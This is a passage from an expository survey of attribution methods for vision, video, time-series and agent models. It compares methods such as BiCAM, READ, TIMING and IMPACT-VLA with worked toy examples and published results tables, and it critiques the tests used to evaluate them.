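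A low result for one class might also mean that the attributions really are worse for that class. Planted features can help separate the two explanations. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (Baer et al., 2025) generates series with distinguishing features at known times, then evaluates the attributions both by removing time points and by measuring their overlap with the planted features. If the overlap is equally good for both classes but the removal results differ, the difference more likely comes from the removal test.

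### A comparison on vision transformers

Published rankings of attribution methods combine several of these choices. In 2026, Su and Luo compared their method, BiCAM, with three others on the vision transformer ViT-B/16. They divided each image into 196 patches and blacked them out one by one, recording the network's accuracy. The table shows the two areas under the accuracy curves for ImageNet, their difference, and two measures of how well each map matched the labelled object.

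| Method | Least important first (higher is better) | Most important first (lower is better) | Difference (higher is better) | Overlap with object (higher is better) | Pixels correctly labelled (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.474 | 0.205 | 0.269 | 0.360 | 0.621 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.514 | 0.174 | 0.340 | 0.203 | 0.586 |
| AGCAM | 0.530 | 0.161 | 0.369 | 0.521 | 0.734 |
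| BiCAM | 0.548 | 0.165 | 0.382 | 0.542 | 0.625 |

BiCAM has the largest difference, and statistical tests support its lead. That lead comes entirely from the curve that removes the least important patches first. BiCAM keeps negative attributions, so on that curve it starts with the patches that count against the class, and removing these should do little harm. This is useful for someone who wants to know what can be removed, but it is no reason to prefer BiCAM for finding the few patches that matter most. AGCAM, which combines attention with gradients and shows only positive evidence, was slightly better at finding those.

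The last two columns compare the maps with a person's outline of the object, so they don't measure faithfulness. Faithfulness and agreement with the outline can conflict, as they did in Su and Luo's choice of layers. BiCAM also divides the attention scores by a constant before turning them into weights, which makes the weights more even. Su and Luo set this constant to 2. On the VOC photographs, raising it to 3 improved the difference between the removal curves from 0.463 to 0.490, but reduced the overlap with the object from 0.370 to 0.206.

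The results support only the conclusion that, when black patches replace parts of ImageNet photographs, BiCAM's order separates useful from dispensable patches slightly better on average for this network. They don't show that BiCAM's attribution is correct for any given photograph, or that the sizes of its values are meaningful, since the removal curves use only their order. We also can't combine these results with Schinagl and colleagues' into one ranking. Both studies tested a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, but they share no attribution method, and Schinagl and colleagues averaged over three fillers while Su and Luo used only black.

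## Which frames or time steps does a vision model rely on?

Every method described so far can run on video if we treat the pixels of each frame as extra features. A clip of 16 frames, each divided into a 14 by 14 grid of patches, has 3,136 patches, compared with 196 for a single image. But time complicates attribution. Neighbouring frames are often nearly identical, so a model that loses one can get the same information from the next, much as the dog detector can do without the ears. Order also matters, since the frames of a door opening show a door closing when played backwards. Removing a frame changes the motion as well as the content, because something has to take its place.

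### A linear model with three time steps

A recurrent model reads the frames in order and carries a running summary, called its state, from each step to the next. A very simple one halves its old state and adds the new input:

h(t) = 0.5·h(t−1) + x(t).

If the state starts at 0 and the three inputs are all 1, the state becomes 1, then 1.5, then 1.75. Substituting each step into the next gives

h(3) = 0.25·x(1) + 0.5·x(2) + x(3).

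The steps therefore contribute 0.25, 0.5 and 1 to the final state, or about 14%, 29% and 57% of it. With a baseline of zero, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values all give these numbers because the model is linear.

If each step has independent noise of equal strength, its share of the output variance is proportional to its squared weight. The squared weights are 0.0625, 0.25 and 1, so the shares are about 5%, 19% and 76%. The last step counts four times as much as the first by contribution and sixteen times as much by variance. Both results are exact, but contributions explain how the state reached 1.75, while variances show which step's errors would disturb it most.

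Even in this model, "removing" a step can mean several things. Setting the second input to zero lowers the final state by 0.5. Deleting the step leaves two inputs of 1 and lowers the final state by 0.25, to 1.5. Replacing the second input with a copy of the first changes nothing, because the two are equal. Most video models need a fixed number of frames, so researchers usually replace a frame with a blank filler or a copy of a neighbouring frame instead of deleting it. A copy keeps the clip looking natural, but it only tests what the frame adds beyond its neighbour.

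### READ: tracing the final state back to the frames

The recurrence is a miniature of a state-space model, a kind of network that updates a state of fixed size as it reads a sequence. Its computation grows in proportion to the length of the sequence, whereas standard attention grows with the square of the length, which is a heavy cost for video. Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026), in *READ*, propose an attribution method for VideoMamba, a video classifier of this type. In simplified notation, each of its layers updates the state by

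h(s) = a(s)·h(s−1) + b(s)·u(s),

where u(s) is the signal from patch s, a(s) sets how much of the old state survives, and b(s) sets how strongly the new signal enters. The earlier example had a = 0.5 and b = 1 throughout. VideoMamba computes both from the video itself, so it can retain some patches and skip others. This makes the state a nonlinear function of the video.

READ runs the network once, records the coefficients a and b, and treats them as constants. The recurrence is then linear, and the contribution of patch s to the final state, at position L, is

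q(s) = a(s+1)·a(s+2)·…·a(L)·b(s)·u(s).

These contributions add up exactly to the final state. READ applies the formula to the backward scan, which processes the clip from the last frame to the first and ends at the class token, which the classifier uses.

Getting from the state to a logit is harder. Each block of the network adds its output to a running vector at the class token, and a final normalisation removes the vector's length before classification. A contribution that only lengthens the vector can't change the logit, so READ keeps only the part of each contribution that changes the vector's direction. The gradient changes from block to block because a typical block moves the vector by 24% of its length and the first block by 97%. READ therefore averages the gradient along the path between the vector before each block and the vector after it, much as Integrated Gradients does between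 a baseline and an image.

READ's remaining first-order approximation is to treat each contribution as if it passed through later blocks unchanged, although those blocks transform it. The attribution of the logit is therefore inexact, even though the split of the state within each block is exact.

READ then adjusts the scores in three ways, which move them further from shares of the logit. A small convolution before the scan mixes each patch with a few neighbours, so READ passes some of the credit back to them. It also keeps only the 96 most heavily weighted channels in each block and reduces the credit of patches whose contributions conflict. For example, if a patch contributes 3 in one place and −2 in another, the contributions sum to 1 and their absolute values sum to 5, so READ multiplies the sum by (1/5)², leaving 0.04. These adjustments helped on Kinetics-400, but on Something-Something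 V2, skipping them improved the frame rankings from 0.154 to 0.174 on the measure described below.

### What READ's frozen coefficients leave out

READ's decomposition gives no credit to a frame that affects the output only by changing the coefficients. Suppose the first frame leaves a state of 1, and the second adds no signal of its own but raises the coefficient a from its usual 0.5 to 0.9. READ credits the first frame with 0.9 and the second with 0, even though the final state would have been 0.5 without the second frame's effect. A frame that only erased the earlier state would also get no credit.

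Trędowicz and colleagues tested how much this might matter by running the network on one clip while copying some of its internal values from another, using 40 pairs of clips per dataset. Copying only the gate, which scales the scan's output, made the network predict the other clip's class in 88% of pairs on Something-Something V2 and 92% on Kinetics-400. Copying the scan's own coefficients did so in at most 2% of pairs. They conclude that READ is right to keep the gate as a fixed multiplier, because this preserves the component that determines the class.

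The same results can also count against the method. When the scan's coefficients were copied, the correlation between the network's logits and the original clip's fell from 1 to 0.26 on one dataset and 0.32 on the other. The coefficients therefore strongly affect the output, although the mismatched values may simply have disrupted the network. The gate's values also come from the video, through earlier blocks. If the gate largely determines the class, a method that holds it fixed leaves out the frames' influence on the gate.

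### How READ performed

Trędowicz and colleagues tested READ on three datasets. Something-Something V2 has 174 classes defined by what a hand does to an object, so a single frame is rarely enough to identify the class. Kinetics-400 has 400 classes of human action, and COIN has 180 everyday procedures, such as opening a champagne bottle. Only 706 of COIN's test videos were still available online, so the COIN results aren't comparable with results on the full test set.

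The table gives the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve, where higher is better, for the middle of three model sizes. MambaLRP is a version of relevance propagation for state-space models.

| Method | Frames: Something-Something | Frames: Kinetics | Frames: COIN | Patches in space and time: Something-Something | Patches: Kinetics | Patches: COIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
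| Random | −0.025 | −0.024 | −0.018 | −0.031 | −0.029 | −0.032 |
| Layer-CAM | 0.095 | 0.049 | 0.063 | 0.302 | 0.258 | 0.243 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.138 | 0.217 | 0.245 | 0.265 |
| MambaLRP | 0.184 | 0.139 | 0.253 | 0.474 | 0.547 | 0.610 |
| READ | 0.154 | 0.144 | 0.298 | 0.390 | 0.452 | 0.547 |

READ ranked whole frames best on COIN and, by a tiny margin, on Kinetics-400. MambaLRP was clearly better at ranking patches on all three datasets, and on the smallest model it also ranked frames better on all three. MambaLRP is usually the better choice for someone who only wants the most faithful map.

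READ's main practical advantage is its low memory use. On the largest model, classifying a clip takes 37 milliseconds, and READ adds 125 milliseconds and 3.47 GB of memory. It can instead process one block at a time and discard the values, which adds 172 milliseconds but only 0.06 GB. An optimised version of MambaLRP adds 143 milliseconds and 7.01 GB. Integrated Gradients with 16 steps adds about two seconds.

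Trędowicz and colleagues also checked for a bias towards the first frame. The backward scan reads this frame just before the class token, so the frame's signal has had the least time to decay. On Kinetics-400, Layer-CAM gave its highest frame score to the first frame in 86.7% of clips, MambaLRP in 67.0% and READ in 28.0%, compared with 6.2% by chance. On the pure-noise clips in the Something-Something V2 version of the test, MambaLRP's scores still fell steadily from the first frame to the last, while READ's showed almost no trend.

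A preference for the first frame may not be an error. In the three-step recurrence, the last input contributes four times as much as the first, and a faithful attribution should show this. VideoMamba may likewise rely more on the frame it reads last. On Something-Something V2, MambaLRP preferred the first frame more often than READ did but still ranked the frames more faithfully.

The other controls rule out some simple failures. Randomising all the network's weights reduced the correlation between READ's old and new maps to at most 0.074. Changing the target from the predicted class to the runner-up reduced the correlation to 0.45 for READ, compared with 0.70 for MambaLRP and 0.32 for Integrated Gradients. Agreement with objects is a weak test, because even a fixed map that always highlights the centre of the picture, and uses neither the video nor the network, does fairly well on it. The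 fixed map's highest point fell on a labelled hand or object in 70% of frames, compared with 81% for READ and 90% for MambaLRP.

COIN's labels give the start and end of each step in a procedure. READ's highest-scoring frame fell within the labelled step in 53% to 59% of clips, depending on model size, compared with about 50% for random scores. Like the object test, this test measures agreement with people's labels, not faithfulness.

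### Separate masks for where and when

READ needs a particular architecture, but methods that search for a mask work with many kinds of video model. The extremal masks used for still images extend to a block of frames, giving one mask over space and time. For a clip of someone putting down a plate, such a mask might highlight the plate in several frames without showing whether the model relied on the plate's appearance or its downward movement. A model that relied on appearance would fail if a hand covered the plate, and one that relied on movement might mistake a lowered lid for a plate.

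In *Disentangling Where and When*, Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli (2026) learn two masks together. The appearance mask selects pixels to keep in each frame, and the method blurs the rest. The motion mask selects whole frames to keep, and the method replaces each of the other frames with a copy of the nearest kept one, which stops the movement but keeps a natural picture. Many of the models they tested have separate outputs for the verb and the noun, such as "put down" and "plate". The method searches for masks that keep both probabilities high while using few pixels and frames. The noun is intended to guide the appearance mask, and the verb to guide the motion mask. A penalty also discourages selecting pixels in frames that the motion mask has discarded.

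Vasu and colleagues penalise masks only for exceeding a target size. STEP, an earlier video method that also optimises a mask, penalises smaller masks too, so its masks tend to grow to the target size. On EPIC-Kitchens-55, a set of kitchen videos filmed from a head-mounted camera, the appearance mask from Vasu and colleagues kept 10.3% of the pixels with one classifier, TSM, while STEP's kept 66.1%.

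The table shows their results for the frame masks with TSM, with a frame mask added to both older methods for comparison. The last column shows the share of clips whose prediction stays the same when only the marked frames remain.

| Dataset and method | Frames kept | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Prediction unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC-Kitchens, extremal masks | 61.5% | 0.50 | 0.53 | 33% |
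| EPIC-Kitchens, STEP | 89.8% | 0.62 | 0.70 | 65% |
| EPIC-Kitchens, separate masks | 24.5% | 0.21 | 0.66 | 98% |
| Something-Something, extremal masks | 64.4% | 0.39 | 0.40 | 55% |
| Something-Something, STEP | 86.7% | 0.44 | 0.48 | 93% |
| Something-Something, separate masks | 22.1% | 0.11 | 0.25 | 13% |

On the kitchen videos, keeping only a quarter of the frames nearly always preserved the model's prediction, and removing them sharply lowered its confidence. On Something-Something V2, removing the marked frames also lowered confidence sharply, but keeping only those frames preserved the prediction in just 13% of clips. Vasu and colleagues treat deletion (removing the marked frames) as the main measure because insertion (keeping only those frames) tends to favour larger masks. That is a fair objection to comparing insertion scores across masks of such different sizes, but the 13% result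 still means that the model usually needed other frames too.

The appearance and motion masks are also only partly separate, because the gradients that shaped each mask came about equally from its intended output and the other one, with median ratios of 0.85 for the appearance mask and 1.23 for the motion mask. Models for Something-Something V2 have only one output, so the method instead biases the motion mask towards frames with a lot of movement. The motion mask for these models therefore partly reflects the video rather than the model.

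The masks can still help locate possible faults in a model. On another set of kitchen videos, the motion mask for the verb "wash" kept an average of 0.8 of the 8 frames, while the model remained about 90% confident. Vasu and colleagues suggest that the model may recognise washing from a still scene, such as a sink, and recommend testing this directly. Because the average is below 1, the mask must have marked no frames to keep in some clips. Even then, the method's formula fills each position from a nearby frame, so some movement may survive. The search is much slower than READ, taking 11.7 seconds per clip, or about 2 seconds per clip when it handles eight together.

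### Sets of frames that are enough on their own

One mask can't show whether other frames would have worked equally well. Wijayasingha (2026), in *Sufficient Frame Subsets for Video Understanding*, applies the idea of sufficient sets of patches to time. A set of frames S is sufficient if

[p(V) − p(V_S)] / p(V) ≤ τ,

where p(V) is the probability of the predicted class for the full video and p(V_S) is the probability when only the frames in S remain. With τ = 0.1, the probability may fall by at most a tenth, for example from 0.8 to 0.72.

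The search starts with all the frames and repeatedly removes the one whose absence leaves the probability highest. It then adds frames back in reverse order of removal until the set is sufficient. To find another set, it hides these frames and starts again with the rest. Finding the first ranking for a 16-frame clip takes 16 + 15 + … + 2 = 135 runs of the model.

Each missing frame becomes a copy of the nearest earlier frame that remains, or the nearest later one if there is none. Wijayasingha compared this with other fillers by measuring how far they moved the model's class probabilities from those for the original video:

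| Filler | UCF101, model MC3-18 | Something-Something V2, model V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier frame | 3.6 | 107.6 |
| Later frame | 3.7 | 116.3 |
| Blend of neighbouring frames | 4.2 | 143.6 |
| Black frame | 10.6 | 189.7 |
| Average frame | 10.9 | 187.4 |

The values are Jensen–Shannon divergences multiplied by 10,000, so zero means identical probabilities. Copies changed both models' probabilities least, but the change was about 30 times greater on Something-Something V2. This fits the idea that removing frames affects the output more when the classes depend on movement, though the two models also differ.

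A small disturbance to the input can hide differences in how much each time step contributes. In the recurrence with three inputs of 1, copying any one input into the other two positions restores the full state of 1.75. Each step is therefore a sufficient set, even though their contributions differ by up to a factor of four. Finding a sufficient set identifies content that is enough to produce the output, but gives little information about how strongly the model weights each step.

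On UCF101, a dataset of everyday actions and sports, MC3-18 needed an average of 1.1 of its 16 frames at τ = 0.1, and its accuracy was 84%, compared with 85% on full videos. A single well-chosen frame, repeated to fill the clip, is therefore usually enough for this model. TimeSformer, a transformer, needed 2.8 of its 8 frames on Something-Something V2, and its accuracy stayed at 48%.

The sets helped explain particular mistakes. MC3-18 often labelled people walking on their hands as doing handstand push-ups, and the single frames that were enough for its prediction looked much the same for both actions. V-JEPA 2 labelled a clip of someone pretending to put an object into a backpack as "stuffing something into something". The sets supporting this answer came mainly from the early frames, before the person took the object back out. When Wijayasingha searched for a set that supported the correct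 class, the set included a frame showing the object's removal, and the probability of that class rose from 0.09 to 0.91. The model could therefore recognise the pretence from the right frames, but the search chose those frames to favour the correct answer, so the result doesn't show how the model weighs them in an ordinary clip.

Wijayasingha also observes that more accurate models seem to have more sufficient sets. V-JEPA 2 averaged 3.6 sets per video and was 67% accurate, while TimeSformer averaged 1.9 and was 48% accurate. But V-JEPA 2 receives twice as many frames, which leaves more room for sets that don't overlap.

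### Key frames

Another way to handle repeated frames is to group them before dividing the credit. Suppose five nearly identical frames show a runner and one frame shows the jump. The model's output increases by 0.5 if the input includes any running frame and by another 0.5 if it includes the jump. Shapley values for single frames give each running frame 0.1 and the jump 0.5, so the run looks unimportant. If one running frame represents all five, the run and the jump each get 0.5.

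*MoCKEFA* (Wijayasingha, 2026) uses the model's output to group frames. The algorithm starts with two adjacent frames and replaces both with whichever one changes the output less. It then extends the group one frame at a time, choosing the best representative at each step, until the change exceeds a threshold and a new group begins. In one 16-frame example, frame 0 could represent frames 0 to 4, frame 14 could represent frames 8 to 15, and frames 5, 6 and 7 each needed their own group. Computing exact Shapley values for the five representative frames requires 2⁵ = 32 combinations, compared with 65,536 for all 16 frames.

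The algorithm tests each group with the rest of the video intact, so replacing every group at once can change the output more than any single replacement did. Users therefore need to check the shortened video as a whole. Grouping also hides differences within a group. In one of Wijayasingha's examples, frames near the edge of a group had higher Shapley values than the group's other frames, probably because they resembled the more important group next to them.

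Wijayasingha fills in missing key frames with copies of other frames rather than using software to generate them. Such software could restore a ball in flight from the frames before and after, much as a generative model can restore a dog's missing tail.

### A model of the retina

Treating time steps as features can also help researchers understand a network's internal computation. In *From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience* (2019), Tanaka, Nayebi and colleagues studied a three-layer convolutional network trained to predict how a salamander's retina responds to films of natural scenes. The network predicted the firing rates of ganglion cells, which send signals from the eye to the brain. Each prediction used 50 by 50 pixels from each of 40 past time bins, or 100,000 values in total.

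They used Integrated Gradients with a uniform, zero-contrast image as the baseline. Since they take the network's response to this image to be zero, the attributions for the 100,000 values add up to the firing rate. To find the circuit behind a response, they attributed it to the units in the first hidden layer instead of the input values. Each unit's attribution is its activity in response to the stimulus, multiplied by the average gradient of the firing rate along the path from the baseline to the stimulus.

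The layer has 8 types of filter, each repeated at 36 by 36 positions, for a total of 10,368 units. When the whole screen flashes, every position receives the same signal, so Tanaka and colleagues could sum the attributions over positions to get 8 numbers, one for each filter type. They then built a small network from the filter types with the largest attributions.

One of their tests used a regular series of flashes that suddenly stops. Retinal cells respond with a large burst at about the time they would have responded to the missing flash, and the trained network does the same. Three filter types were enough to reproduce the burst. One, which responds to darkening, explained most of the small responses to the ordinary flashes. The other two, which respond to brightening, explained the burst. One of these has a memory long enough to cover several earlier flashes, so its activity, and therefore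 the timing of the burst, can depend on the interval between them.

The baseline determines whether the missing flash can get any credit. With a zero-contrast baseline it gets none, just as the whale's black skin gets none with a black baseline. When Tanaka and colleagues also tried a baseline in which the flashes continued, the credit concentrated on the first missing flash. The first baseline shows which past light produced the burst, while the second shows why the cell responded differently than it would have if the flashes had continued.

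For three other responses, including the burst when a moving bar reverses direction, the small circuits matched explanations that neuroscientists had already proposed, which is encouraging evidence that the method can find real mechanisms. The three-part circuit for the missing flash was new, and only experiments on retinas can show whether they use it. The weights in these circuits also depend on the stimulus, and some quickly changed sign during the bar's reversal. Each small circuit therefore describes the network's response to one kind of stimulus, not a fixed set of connections.

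### TIMING: changing the path for time series

The straight path from a zero baseline scales every time step by the same factor, which is a weakness for sequences. For example, a series of 1, 3, 2 passes through 0.5, 1.5, 1. The ratios between the steps never change, so the path never includes a series with one part missing and the rest intact. Like a dimmed photograph, the scaled-down series may also be unlike the data the model was trained on.

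Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, modify Integrated Gradients by holding randomly chosen segments at their real values while the rest rises from zero. If M is 1 for the points that change and 0 for those that stay fixed, the path is

α(M ⊙ x) + (1 − M) ⊙ x, for α from 0 to 1.

The method averages each value's attribution over the random masks in which that value changes. It uses whole segments because a few consecutive values preserve a recognisable pattern, which isolated values may not. It can draw a new mask at each point along the path instead of repeating the whole calculation for every mask.

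TIMING loses completeness, as the product model x₁·x₂ shows. At (1, 1), each feature gets ½ if both rise together, but the first gets 1 if it rises while the second stays at 1. If the two cases are equally likely, each feature gets 0.75 on average, for a total of 1.5 when the score is only 1. For the two-cue dog detector, the same average gives each cue 0.25, because a cue gets nothing when the other is already present. TIMING therefore gives more credit to features that matter only in combination and less to features that can replace each other. This can be useful, but the results aren't shares of the score.

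Jang and colleagues also introduced a test that removes points one at a time, in order of the absolute size of their attributions, and adds up the absolute changes in the model's output. If removing one point raises the output by 0.3 and removing the next lowers it by 0.3, the total is 0.6, whereas removing both together would show no change. On hospital records used to predict whether patients would die, TIMING scored 0.366 after 50 removals, compared with 0.342 for ordinary Integrated Gradients and 0.204 for Extrmask, the best of the mask-based methods. The gain was much larger on boiler sensor data, at 1.578 against 0.752.

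The order of removal can inflate scores on this test, because alternating between points that raise the output and points that lower it makes the output move back and forth. Jang and colleagues warn against using the signs of the attributions to choose such an order. On artificial series where they knew which points determined the answer, TIMING recovered fewer of those points than the best mask-based method, with a recall score of 0.434 against 0.851. The model may not have used all of those points, as with ChaosMining's planted photographs. The TIMING experiments covered medical, industrial and sensor recordings but not video. In video, a segment would contain whole frames, so holding it fixed would mix real frames with darkened ones.

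## Which observations drive the actions of an agent that sees?

An agent, such as a program that plays a video game or controls a robot arm, uses what it sees to choose an action, and the action changes what it sees next. An image classifier's output, by contrast, has no effect on the next image it receives. The agent's policy is the network that turns observations into actions, and an episode is one complete attempt at the task. Blanking out one camera image may change the next action, and with it every later observation in the episode. We therefore have to specify whether an attribution explains the next action or the result of the whole episode.

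Even for a very simple agent, an image's effect on the next action can differ from its effect on the agent's final position. Suppose a robot starts 8 metres from a door and at each step moves half the distance that its camera shows. In three steps it moves 4, 2 and 1 metres and ends 1 metre from the door. If the first image wrongly shows a distance of zero but the later images are correct, the robot stays still, then moves 4 and 2 metres, and ends 2 metres from the door. It also ends 2 metres away if the same error occurs only in the second image or only in the third. The error changes the next action by 4, 2 or 1 metres, depending on which image is wrong, but it always changes the final position by 1 metre.

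We have to run the robot again to find this out. If we corrupt the first image and replay the other two from the original recording, the robot moves 0, 2 and 1 metres and ends 5 metres away, because the recorded images don't show that it has fallen behind. A closed-loop test reruns the agent and its surroundings together, and can also reveal errors that grow, as when a gripper closes slightly too early and knocks over the cup it was meant to lift.

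### Blurring one spot in a game

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made heat maps for agents that had learned to play Atari video games by trial and error. Each agent's network produces a logit for every possible action, which together determine the policy, and a value estimate, which predicts how much reward the agent will collect from then on. The method blurs a small spot in the latest frame and measures how much each output changes. For a spot centred on position (i, j) at time t, the altered frame is

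Φ(Iₜ; i, j) = Iₜ ⊙ (1 − M) + A(Iₜ) ⊙ M,

where A(Iₜ) is a blurred copy of the frame and M is a soft-edged mask that fades out around the spot. If u is the list of logits, V the value estimate, and u′ and V′ the same outputs after the blur, the attributions are

S_policy = ½‖u − u′‖² and S_value = ½(V − V′)².

Blurring a spot around every fifth pixel in each direction of an 80 by 80 frame takes 256 runs of the network, and the same runs produce both maps. The value map comes closer to describing the whole episode, but it explains only a prediction. The blur changes only the network's copy of the frame, not the game.

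Greydanus and colleagues could not tell from a Space Invaders agent's play alone whether it aimed at single aliens or fired into crowds. The policy map highlighted a particular alien before the agent shot at it, and the value map highlighted the same alien as the reward approached.

The Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. While the agent lined up this shot, the maps highlighted its own paddle and very little else, not even the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent was exploiting the game's predictability with a precise series of moves.

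Another possible explanation is the network's memory. The method blurs only the latest frame, and the ball's earlier positions remain in memory, so blurring the ball once may change little even if the agent relies on it. Blurring the ball in every frame would help distinguish between these explanations. After the winning shot, the maps centred on the ball. The ball may still have affected the agent's next action, but neither paddle could change the result any more.

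Greydanus and colleagues also tested the method on agents whose strategy they knew. They added pixels at the top of the screen that encoded an expert player's most likely move, and trained some agents to copy the expert. Control agents received random pixels there. The two kinds of agent played equally convincingly, but the maps clearly showed which ones used the hints. Of 31 students who compared one agent of each kind, 35.5% chose the control agent as the more robust before seeing the maps, and 58.1% did afterward.

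### Changing the game instead of the pixels

Most claims based on such maps have not been tested in a comparable way. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers and found further experimental evidence for only three. They then tested three hypotheses of their own by changing the game's state, such as the position of the bricks, and having the game render the new frame. This avoids the unnatural images that blurring or covering pixels can produce.

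In Breakout, a good player can knock a tunnel through the wall of bricks and bounce the ball behind it. Saliency maps often highlight the tunnel, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, the highlighting weakened on the left and strengthened on the right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well didn't restore the original pattern. The map therefore depended on the tunnel's position, not just its presence.

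In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as prominent in the maps as the player's figure. Atrey and colleagues fixed the score, randomised it, reset it repeatedly or made it count down. The agent collected less reward, by amounts that depended on the change, but the score remained about as prominent. The maps correctly showed that the score mattered to the agent, but not how the agent used it.

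Their third hypothesis was that the agent had learned to watch for nearby enemies, because these seemed to stand out more in the maps. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relationship between an enemy's distance and its prominence, which was enough on its own to cast doubt on the hypothesis. Moving the enemies also had almost no effect.

These results are stronger evidence against people's interpretations of the maps than against the maps themselves. A map may accurately show that an output depends on the pixels around one tunnel, but this doesn't establish that the agent recognises tunnels elsewhere. Atrey and colleagues recommend using maps to form hypotheses and experiments to test them.

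In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) combined maps with experiments in this way. They added up attributions over whole objects and compared agents trained with four learning algorithms. In Breakout, the bricks received about 60% of the attribution for agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, and about 20% for the others. Recolouring the bricks severely reduced the first group's rewards and barely affected the second group's. Recolouring the score display and the wall above the bricks, which received little attribution, had no measurable effect on any of the agents. The totals therefore predicted which agents would fail when the bricks changed colour, but this doesn't show that the maps are correct at every pixel.

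### Action values and state values

A DQN agent's network gives each action a Q-value, an estimate of the future reward if the agent takes that action now. The Q-value combines how good the situation is with how good the action is compared with the alternatives, and the network has no separate outputs for the policy and the value estimate. Suppose hiding the displayed score lowers the Q-value for left from 10 to 6 and for right from 9 to 5. The expected reward is much lower, but the agent still prefers left by the same margin.

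In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) tested five hiding methods separately on these two quantities. They measured the state value by the Q-value of the chosen action, and the action value by that action's advantage, which is its Q-value minus the value of the state. They ran insertion tests on 1,000 frames from each of four games. The table compares occlusion with SARFA, a method designed to isolate what affects the chosen action in particular. Higher scores are better. Both the methods and the test used black as the filler.

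| Game | State value: occlusion | State value: SARFA | Action value: occlusion | Action value: SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 3.08 | 0.83 | 1.23 | 1.70 |
| Breakout | 3.16 | 1.97 | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| Frostbite | 5.65 | 1.53 | 0.59 | 1.22 |
| Space Invaders | 1.01 | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.59 |

In all four games, occlusion did better than SARFA on state values and worse on action values. For example, every method except SARFA regularly highlighted the displayed score, which is a good guide to how well the game is going. None of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues examined highlighted it. In Breakout, versions of LIME beat both occlusion and SARFA.

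The choice of filler affected the results as much as the choice of method. When the test used random pixels as filler, occlusion's state-value result for Pac-Man fell to 0.54, below the 0.85 for a random map. Changing occlusion's own filler from black to grey raised this result to 2.98, but lowered its result on the test with black filler to roughly the level of a random map.

Huber and colleagues also found that randomising the network's output layer, which affects the decision most directly, changed the maps from Greydanus and colleagues' formula surprisingly little. The formula adds up changes in all the outputs, whether or not they affect the choice. If blurring a region lowers every logit by 1, the action probabilities stay the same, but the formula still scores that region as important. When Huber and colleagues used only the chosen action's output, the maps became much more sensitive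 to the randomisation.

### From a robot's next action to its success

Many recent robot policies are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. *Embodied Interpretability* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) masks regions of the image and measures the effect on the predicted action. It reports that the share of attribution on regions irrelevant to the task predicts how well a policy generalises. This helps detect when a policy relies on the wrong regions, but a region that strongly affects the next action may have little effect on whether the robot succeeds.

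*IMPACT-VLA* (Kim and Park, 2026) attributes the success of a whole task to the inputs a policy receives in each phase of the task. It studies the policy OpenVLA-OFT on 30 simulated robot-arm tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. The policy has four inputs: an outside camera, a wrist camera, readings of the arm's own position, and the instruction. The method divides one successful run into three to six phases at points where the arm's movement changes. Each input in each phase is one feature, so a run with five phases has 20 features.

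To remove a feature, they replace that input with an average image or reading, or an empty instruction, for the length of the phase. They rerun the task from the start, with new camera images that show where the arm has moved. The score is 1 if the robot succeeds and 0 if it fails, and Shapley values divide the average score among the features. For the robot at the door, Shapley values based on distance would give each of the three images an equal share of the 7 metres of progress.

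Kim and Park estimate the Shapley values by adding the features in 128 random orders, which takes 2,688 runs for 20 features. The average error was below 0.03 in artificial examples with known answers.

In 25 of the 30 tasks, the most important input changed at least once between neighbouring phases. In tasks with different goals, for example, the instruction mattered most near the start, and the wrist camera and position readings became more important later. The count doesn't measure the size of these changes, so it may include swaps between inputs with almost equal attributions.

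Kim and Park compared their rankings with those from a static method that measures only the immediate change in the action. They ran deletion and insertion tests and scored them by the robot's success in reruns. The deletion column shows the loss of success, so higher is better in both columns.

| Method | Success lost by replacing top features | Success regained by keeping only them |
|---|---|---|
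| IMPACT-VLA | 0.810 | 0.104 |
| Removing one feature at a time, closed-loop | 0.780 | 0.017 |
| Static change in action | 0.670 | 0.030 |
| Random order | 0.278 | 0.005 |

The static method was much better than chance, so the effect on the next action carries information about success. IMPACT-VLA was clearly better on both tests, but it had an advantage because both the tests and the method measure success in reruns. Removing one feature at a time did about as well as IMPACT-VLA at finding inputs whose loss causes failure. Even IMPACT-VLA regained little success with up to five features, which suggests that the policy needs many inputs during a task.

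Kim and Park also report that, for certain pairs of features, removing the earlier one made the later one 3.3 times as valuable. But they selected these pairs for having negative interactions, which by definition means that the later feature adds more when the earlier one is missing. In fresh runs, which provide better evidence, the strongest negative interactions averaged −0.066, so some redundancy remained, though less consistently for individual pairs.

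A later input can let the robot complete the task without returning the arm to its original path. This happened in 62.5% of the redundant pairs that Kim and Park examined for recovery, so comparing the arm's path with the original would miss many successful recoveries. The study covers only one policy in simulation, and each analysis starts from a successful run, so it can't explain why the robot fails when all its inputs are intact.

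### Blocking routes inside the policy

Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Trace*, also judged inputs by whether the robot completed its task, but they blocked attention inside the network instead of altering the inputs. A transformer policy first processes the image and instruction, which can exchange information through attention, and then generates actions that draw on both. They blocked attention at either stage in two policies, π0.5 and OpenVLA. The table gives success rates in percent, each from 200 episodes, on four groups of LIBERO tasks.

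| Policy and blocked route | LIBERO-10 | Goal | Spatial | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, nothing blocked | 93.5 | 96.0 | 98.5 | 99.5 |
| π0.5, image to actions | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
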